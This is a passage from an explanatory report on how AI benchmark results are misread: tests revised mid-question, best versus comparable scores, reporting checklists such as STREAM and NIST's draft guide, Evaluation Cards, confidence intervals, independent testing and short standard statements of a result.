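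Another market, Manifold's *Top FrontierMath score in 2025*, had different rules for the same benchmark and year. It accepted the highest publicly reported score and allowed systems that ran for a week or more, with no cost limit. Someone could therefore have predicted the same progress in both markets and won only one bet.

### When the test changes before the deadline

A benchmark may also change while a forecasting question is open. For the 2025 survey, Lifland said that only the original FrontierMath problems would count, apart from small corrections. The 2026 survey's question about Tier 4, reproduced in Manifold's *What will be the best FrontierMath Tier 4 score by Dec 31*, instead uses an updated version if the difficulty is comparable.

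That rule mattered in June 2026, when Epoch AI released its corrected problems. In May, traders had put the chance of a score below 80% at about 84%. Claude Fable 5 then scored 88% on the corrected Tier 4. The corrections affected 19 of the original 50 problems, and if none of those 19 could be solved as originally written and graded, no model could have scored above 62% on the old version. Forecasters who expected 60% to 70% may therefore have underestimated AI less than the result suggests.

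METR's time horizons pose a similar problem. Manifold's *What will be the METR time horizon doubling time in 2026* can also be resolved using an updated set of tasks, provided it is a clear successor with comparable difficulty at each task length. METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks in November 2026, so the judge may have to decide whether the updated set qualifies.

New results can also arrive during a survey. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that experts expected the longest 80% horizon to reach 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, up from 1.5 hours when the survey opened in April. METR added Claude Mythos Preview on 8 May, near the end of the survey, so only late respondents could have seen that result.

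People may learn little about AI's wider effects even from a benchmark forecast that has been clearly resolved. The 2025 respondents expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach a combined annualised revenue of $16 billion, but the actual figure was $30.4 billion. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* notes that the respondents' median forecast for human-level machine intelligence was 2030, and suggests that their accuracy on benchmarks would "naively" put AI on track for that date. However, respondents who expected it after 2030 predicted the benchmarks about as well as those who expected it sooner, so the scores give little reason to prefer either group's date.

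### The highest score or a comparable one

A regulator who wants to know whether a model is dangerous needs the highest score testers can get from it. Suppose a model can break into a certain network in 5% of its attempts. A test with one attempt will detect this ability only 5% of the time, while a test with 32 attempts will detect it 81% of the time. Attackers can also keep trying, and they will know when they have succeeded.

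A high score on such a test shows that the model has the ability, even if it needed an unusual harness to show it. A low score is much weaker evidence that the ability is absent, because a better prompt or more computing power might have revealed it.

Forecasters need consistent test conditions to measure a trend. The gain on FrontierMath in 2025 was about 17 points if measured from o3's official starting score of 24%, but 22 points if measured from 18.7%, Epoch AI's own highest score for o3. Epoch AI's first test of o3 had produced a score of about 10%. The Center for AI Safety avoids this problem on SWE-bench Pro by running models from GPT-4o onwards in its own set-up, with documented hardware.

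Fixed conditions can also distort a trend if they hold back newer models. If Epoch AI had kept its old limit on generated text, for example, progress would probably have looked slower than it was. Rerunning an older model under the new limit shows how much of a rise in scores comes from the change in limit.

AI Digest's cost limit is a compromise between the two approaches, but it does not hold conditions constant either. If a person would cost $1,000 per problem, an AI that costs $100 per attempt can make ten attempts. If the price falls to $10, the same model can make 100 attempts and may reach a higher consensus score. The best score within the limit can therefore rise without a better model. The limit is useful for predicting what AI can do for a given sum, but the resulting scores reflect both falling prices and growing ability.

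Regulators sometimes need comparable scores as well. The EU AI Act requires them to decide whether a model matches the most advanced ones, so they have to test all of these models under similar conditions. But they need the highest score they can get from a model when they judge how much harm it could do.

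## Reporting standards and the misreadings each would prevent

Readers have to know how the tester got a model's score, whether they need its highest score or a comparable one. Several groups have proposed voluntary rules for what to publish with a score. Most of these rules date from 2025 or 2026, and most published results fall far short of them.

### Checklists for full reports

The most detailed checklist is STREAM, a standard for the system cards that companies publish with new models. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) developed it in *STREAM (ChemBio)* with advice from 23 experts in government, companies, universities and civil society. It covers only benchmarks for chemical and biological dangers, although the team expects it to be fairly easy to extend. Under its 28 criteria, a company should report details such as the exact model version, the number of tasks, a sample question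 with an answer, the number of runs, the uncertainty of the score and details of any human baseline. The company should also explain how it drew out the model's abilities and what result would have changed its conclusion. Because STREAM covers only reporting, a company could meet every criterion with a bad test.

*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* compared three companies' reports from spring 2025 with the STREAM standard. OpenAI's report on o3 at least partly met 11 of the 20 criteria that applied to one benchmark, and 8 of 22 for another. Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4 met at most 11 of 23 for any benchmark, and Google's on Gemini 2.5 Pro at most 5 of 19. All three reports came out before STREAM, so these figures are a baseline rather than a compliance rate. The graders had helped write the standard, though they asked the companies for comments before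 settling the grades.

In one case in the comparison, the choice of test format hid progress. On a test of troubleshooting in virology labs, OpenAI reported 59% for both o3 and the older o1, using a format in which the model picks one right answer. The test's makers recommend a harder format in which the model has to find all the right answers. On that format, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. They published this recommendation after OpenAI's report, so OpenAI could not have followed it. But a reader who knew only the first result could have concluded that o3 was no better than o1 at this task.

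In January 2026, the US standards institute NIST published a draft guide for technical staff who run automated benchmarks, known as AI 800-2. Smith (2026), in *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices*, reports that it recommends confidence intervals or standard errors and warns against claims that go beyond what the benchmark covers. It also treats internet access during a test as a particularly important choice, because a model may find the answers online. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* invited comments until 31 March. NIST appears not to have issued a final version since, although it has moved on to other drafts. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), from November, asks for comments on one about "uplift", or how much AI helps people carry out a task. ("SI" stands for "super intelligence", the US government's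 new term for AI.)

Nobody seems to have measured how many evaluators follow AI 800-2. AI standards often lack a formal way to measure adoption, according to a NIST report described in GovCIO Media's *NIST Report Urges Measurable Outcomes for AI Standards*.

Other governments have built on the NIST draft. *Best Practice* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, gives guidance from institutes in nine countries and the EU on how outside evaluators should choose and run automated tests, but it leaves out how to interpret the results. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *What information should AI evaluators share?* covers interpretation more fully. It proposes that evaluators state at least the purpose of the test, the method, the model and its settings, the limits and uncertainty of the result, and any conflicts of interest,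 which would have included OpenAI's funding of FrontierMath.

### Shared records of results

Every Eval Ever, launched in February 2026, is a common file format and public collection for benchmark results. Evaluators can convert the output of several popular testing programs into this format and upload it. Evaluation Cards combine these records with descriptions of the benchmarks and models. Reuel and colleagues designed the Cards to collect what others have already published, so that nobody has to fill in another form. For each score, the Cards show whether the settings needed to repeat the test are missing, how complete the documentation is, who reported the result and whether it is comparable with others. A summary view for policymakers gives this information in plain sentences, such as "How this model was prompted during testing is not documented."

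The maximum output length is missing for 95.6% of the results in the collection, and the temperature, which controls how random the model's choice of words is, is missing for 93.9%. For agentic tests, the fields for the evaluation plan and its limits are always empty. The median benchmark has 10.7% of the documentation that the Cards call for.

These figures may make companies look more secretive than they are. Some records come from leaderboards, which may leave out settings that the company published elsewhere, and some reasoning models do not let users choose a temperature.

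The EvalEval Coalition, the research group behind the Cards, also marks results as "verified" when an organisation uploads them through its own account. The mark confirms who submitted a score, but it is easy to misread as confirmation that someone repeated the test.

### Error bars, independent tests and audits

Confidence intervals are the easiest improvement to make. Miller's formula needs only the score and the number of tasks, yet most benchmark papers compare results without such statistics. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada says almost all evaluations should include intervals, and gives the example of a model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly, with an interval of 74% to 89%. Miller's formula gives 76% to 90%, probably because the department used a method better suited to small samples.

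The Canadian guidance also warns that a model with 87 correct answers may be no better than one with 83, because their intervals overlap. That is right in this case, but overlap is only a rough test. On 500 tasks, scores of 75.0% and 80.6% have overlapping intervals, yet the 5.6-point gap is larger than the 5.1 points that chance would usually explain.

An interval should also come with a note on what it covers. NIST distinguishes a model's accuracy on the exact questions in a test from its expected accuracy on similar questions. Readers usually care about the second, which is more uncertain.

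ARC Prize offers independent testing through its ARC Prize Verified programme, which counts a score as verified only if ARC Prize measured it on hidden tasks. A panel of academics, including Melanie Mitchell, who criticised benchmarks whose names overstate what they measure, audits the process. Five AI labs have donated to ARC Prize, which says that donations do not influence its testing. Leading companies use the scheme. OpenAI's launch post for GPT-6 Astra, for example, quoted a score that ARC Prize had measured.

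PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* describes a voluntary NIST programme that tests models on data they have not seen. NIST planned to start in summer 2026 with a few outside models and cautioned against reading too much into early results.

An independent tester who uses a faulty benchmark will still get a faulty score. Ganhotra proposes a rule for the benchmarks themselves, "no leaderboard without an audit trail". Every score should come with the results of a manual review of the tasks, a list of requirements that the tests check but the tasks do not mention, and an account of what the benchmark's makers did to limit leaks. If some tasks are cleaner than the rest, the leaderboard should also give a score for those tasks alone.

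Even OpenAI's audits of SWE-bench do not follow this rule. Ganhotra points out that the company published its findings but not its verdict on each task, so nobody else can calculate a model's score on the sound tasks alone. OpenAI and Anthropic have begun to mention memorisation in footnotes to their SWE-bench scores. But they also advertise results on internal benchmarks that outsiders cannot check, such as GPT-5.5's 73.1% on OpenAI's "Expert-SWE (Internal)". Ganhotra would apply the rule to those as well.

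### Testing the proposals on the seven cases

The next table assumes that everyone had followed each proposal and that STREAM covered all subjects. "Prevented" means the misleading score or comparison would not have appeared. "Easier to catch" means an attentive reader could have found the mistake sooner.

| Misreading | Full report (STREAM, NIST) | Evaluation Cards | Independent test | Audit trail |
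|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC: Llama 3.1's score taken for a result on Chollet's puzzles | Easier to catch | Easier to catch | Left alone | Left alone |
| MMLU: Gemini Ultra's lead over GPT-4 | Left alone | Easier to catch | Prevented | Left alone |
| FrontierMath: o3's 25% taken for the released model's level | Easier to catch | Easier to catch | Easier to catch | Left alone |
| Chatbot Arena: Llama 4 Maverick's second place | Left alone | Easier to catch | Prevented, if the tester checks the version | Left alone |
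| SWE-bench Verified: scores taken at face value | Left alone | Left alone | Left alone | Easier to catch |
| ARC-AGI-3: GPT-6 Astra's 99.9% set against GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% | Left alone | Easier to catch | Left alone | Left alone |
| METR: horizons taken for the time an AI can work alone | Left alone | Easier to catch | Left alone | Left alone |

Fuller reports would have changed little, because in several cases the details were already public. But STREAM requires a sample question, and one about minerals could have kept readers from confusing ARC with the grid puzzles of ARC-AGI.

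Evaluation Cards do better in the table because the warning appears next to the score. For example, they flag scores for the same model and benchmark that differ by more than five points, and Gemini Ultra's 83.7% and 90.0% differ by 6.3. But these warnings help only people who look up the score there, which readers of a launch post or news story may never do.

Independent testing could have prevented two of the misreadings, but it has also failed in practice. The Arena was independent of Meta but still rated a version of Maverick that Meta did not release. ARC Prize tested both Astra and Sol, but it ran Sol in only one of the two harnesses, so people compared scores from different harnesses.

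An audit can miss faults as well. SWE-bench Verified contained many even though software developers had screened its tasks before the release.

The table has no column for confidence intervals because they would not have prevented any of the seven misreadings. In each case, either the gap was too large to be due to chance or the mistake was about what the number meant. Intervals do help prevent smaller errors, such as treating GPT-5's 0.4-point lead over Claude Opus 4.1 on SWE-bench Verified as real.

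### The shortest useful statement of a result

A long report is of little use to someone who sees only a chart or a headline. For that reader, the question is how few details need to accompany the number. Each part of the following list would have helped with at least one well-known mistake:

| Part of the statement | What readers missed without it |
|---|---|
| Model version and date | Meta had entered an experimental version of Maverick on the Arena |
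| Benchmark and edition | Llama 3.1's "ARC" was AI2's science test |
| Subset and number of tasks | GPT-5's 74.9% on SWE-bench Verified covered 477 of 500 tasks |
| Harness and tools | Astra's 99.9% and Sol's 7.8% came from different harnesses |
| Attempts and reasoning effort | Gemini Ultra answered each MMLU question 32 times |
| Score with its unit and interval | METR's hours are human working time, at a 50% success rate |
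| Who ran the test | OpenAI had measured o3's 25% on FrontierMath itself |

The list leaves out the exact prompt, the temperature, the hardware and the grader. Other evaluators need these to repeat a test, but they can find them in a full report if the statement links to one. Faults in the tasks are harder to include because a company may not know about them. Once someone corrects them, readers can use the edition number to tell which scores came before the correction.

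The claim that o3 solves 25% of FrontierMath is a good one to rewrite, because some of the details are missing and the statement has to admit it:

A preview version of OpenAI's o3 (December 2024) solved 25.2% of the 180 problems in the November 2024 edition of FrontierMath (95% confidence interval 19% to 32%). OpenAI ran the test itself and used a very large amount of computing power per problem. It has not published the harness, the tools or the number of attempts.

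The interval covers only chance in the choice of problems, so it does not make up for the missing details. A newspaper can't fit all this in a headline, but it could print "Unreleased OpenAI model solves a quarter of hard maths test, company reports". Readers would then know that the public may not get this model and that nobody else has checked the score.

A comparison should state how each score was obtained, and the chart itself should show every difference in method. Under this standard, Google could still have printed 90.0% for Gemini Ultra next to 86.4% for GPT-4, but it would have had to write "32 answers per question" under Gemini's bar and "one answer per question" under GPT-4's.

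### Checks for readers when the details are missing

The EvalEval Coalition advises policymakers to treat a company's score as "a claim, not an audited fact". A few quick checks can show how much weight the claim can bear:

- **Estimate the margin of error.** Divide 100 by the square root of the number of tasks. The result is roughly the largest 95% margin in percentage points, which is 10 points for 100 tasks and 4.5 points for 500. For a gap between two models, multiply it by 1.4. This works for percentages of tasks solved, but not for Arena ratings or METR's horizons.
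- **Look for small print about the conditions.** Labels such as "cons@64", "best of 5" or "with tools" often appear beside only one of the bars in a chart.
- **Search for a second source.** In the few cases where several organisations had reported the same measure, Reuel and colleagues found differences of more than five points in 51.9% of them. Another tester could therefore easily get a noticeably different result.
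- **Check the model's release date.** A study published this month may have tested a model that its maker has replaced twice since.
- **Do not count a missing score as a failure.** Agarwal and Jain (2026), in *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models*, found no standard results in the areas they surveyed for 10 of the 12 organisations in an Indian government programme. This doesn't show that their models are weak. The four leading models in the same survey had no reported score on MMLU, probably because that test is too easy for them.

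### Uniform harnesses, hidden questions and cost

A uniform harness can make a model look weaker than it is, as OpenAI argued about ARC-AGI-3. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science accepts this point and lets prompts and settings differ when the aim is to find out what each model can do, but it still wants evaluators to grade all answers the same way. Evaluators should then record every change and its effect, because they can tune a prompt until it works on the test questions but little else.

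The objection to making everyone use the same harness therefore doesn't apply to making everyone describe the one they used. For rankings, other evaluators can follow ARC Prize and publish a score from each kind of harness.

Keeping test questions hidden protects a benchmark from contamination, but it also prevents outsiders from checking the questions for mistakes. Wohnig, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking is Broken*, add that private benchmarks give a great deal of authority to whoever runs them. They propose tests more like university entrance exams. The organisers keep the questions secret until the test, replace some of them after each round and then publish the old ones. Before each round, they publish a digital fingerprint of the questions so that others can later confirm that nobody changed them. Outsiders could then find mistakes, but only after the scores had appeared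 in the news.

Publishing a benchmark's questions does not guarantee that anyone checks them. The tasks in SWE-bench Verified were public and almost all of FrontierMath's problems were private, yet the extent of the errors in each became known only about 18 months after its release.

Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada recommends that benchmark makers publish some questions and keep the rest hidden. It warns that the hidden part has to be large, because developers can use the published questions to generate similar ones for training.

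Cost is a good argument against requiring repeated runs, human testers or audits, but not against requiring the short statement. A company that has run a test already knows its settings and can print them in two or three sentences. A single run of GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, by comparison, cost at least $17,300. The Canadian guidance suggests asking for more disclosure where a system could do more harm, which would spare a small company with a low-risk product most of this expense.

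Some details are also worth keeping secret. A harness may contain methods that a company does not want its rivals to copy. The company can withhold the code, say that it used its own harness, and add a score from a public one. McCaslin and colleagues propose that companies show details that could help someone build a weapon to an independent body, such as a government AI safety institute, and print that body's statement in their reports. Companies could handle trade secrets the same way, although readers would then have to trust the independent body.

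### Caveats that are harder to drop

Even a complete statement doesn't prevent a misreading if people repeat only the percentage. This is the most serious objection to reporting standards, because four of the seven misreadings happened even though the source disclosed the caveat clearly. One response is to put the caveat in the number or the name itself, so that removing it takes effort.

Rounding is the simplest example. If METR had given Claude Opus 4.5's horizon only as "roughly 2 to 20 hours", people would have had no exact figure to repeat without the interval. Forecasters would have lost little, since they could still have found the exact estimate in the data. METR could also give its horizons in "human-hours" instead of hours, which would make it harder to mistake them for the time an AI can work alone.

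Edition numbers in names help for the same reason. Readers can see from the name "ARC-AGI-2" that there is more than one ARC-AGI. FrontierMath has no edition number in its name, so readers can't tell from the name whether a score comes from before or after the corrections of June 2026. But people can drop edition numbers too, and LLM Stats lists ARC-AGI scores without them.

Companies could show error bars for every score on their charts and put scores from different conditions in separate panels. Readers could then see when two models are practically tied, even in a screenshot without the footnotes. Companies have little reason to do this when it makes their lead look smaller, so benchmark makers and independent testers would probably have to do it first.

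Old scores need a label as well. In February 2026, OpenAI asked other developers to stop reporting SWE-bench Verified, but earlier scores remain in launch posts and tables, mostly without a warning. Websites that collect scores could mark them "retired" and give the date and the reason. Evaluation Cards already have a field for whether a benchmark is still maintained or has been replaced, but it was blank for all 635 benchmarks in the collection when Reuel and colleagues analysed it.
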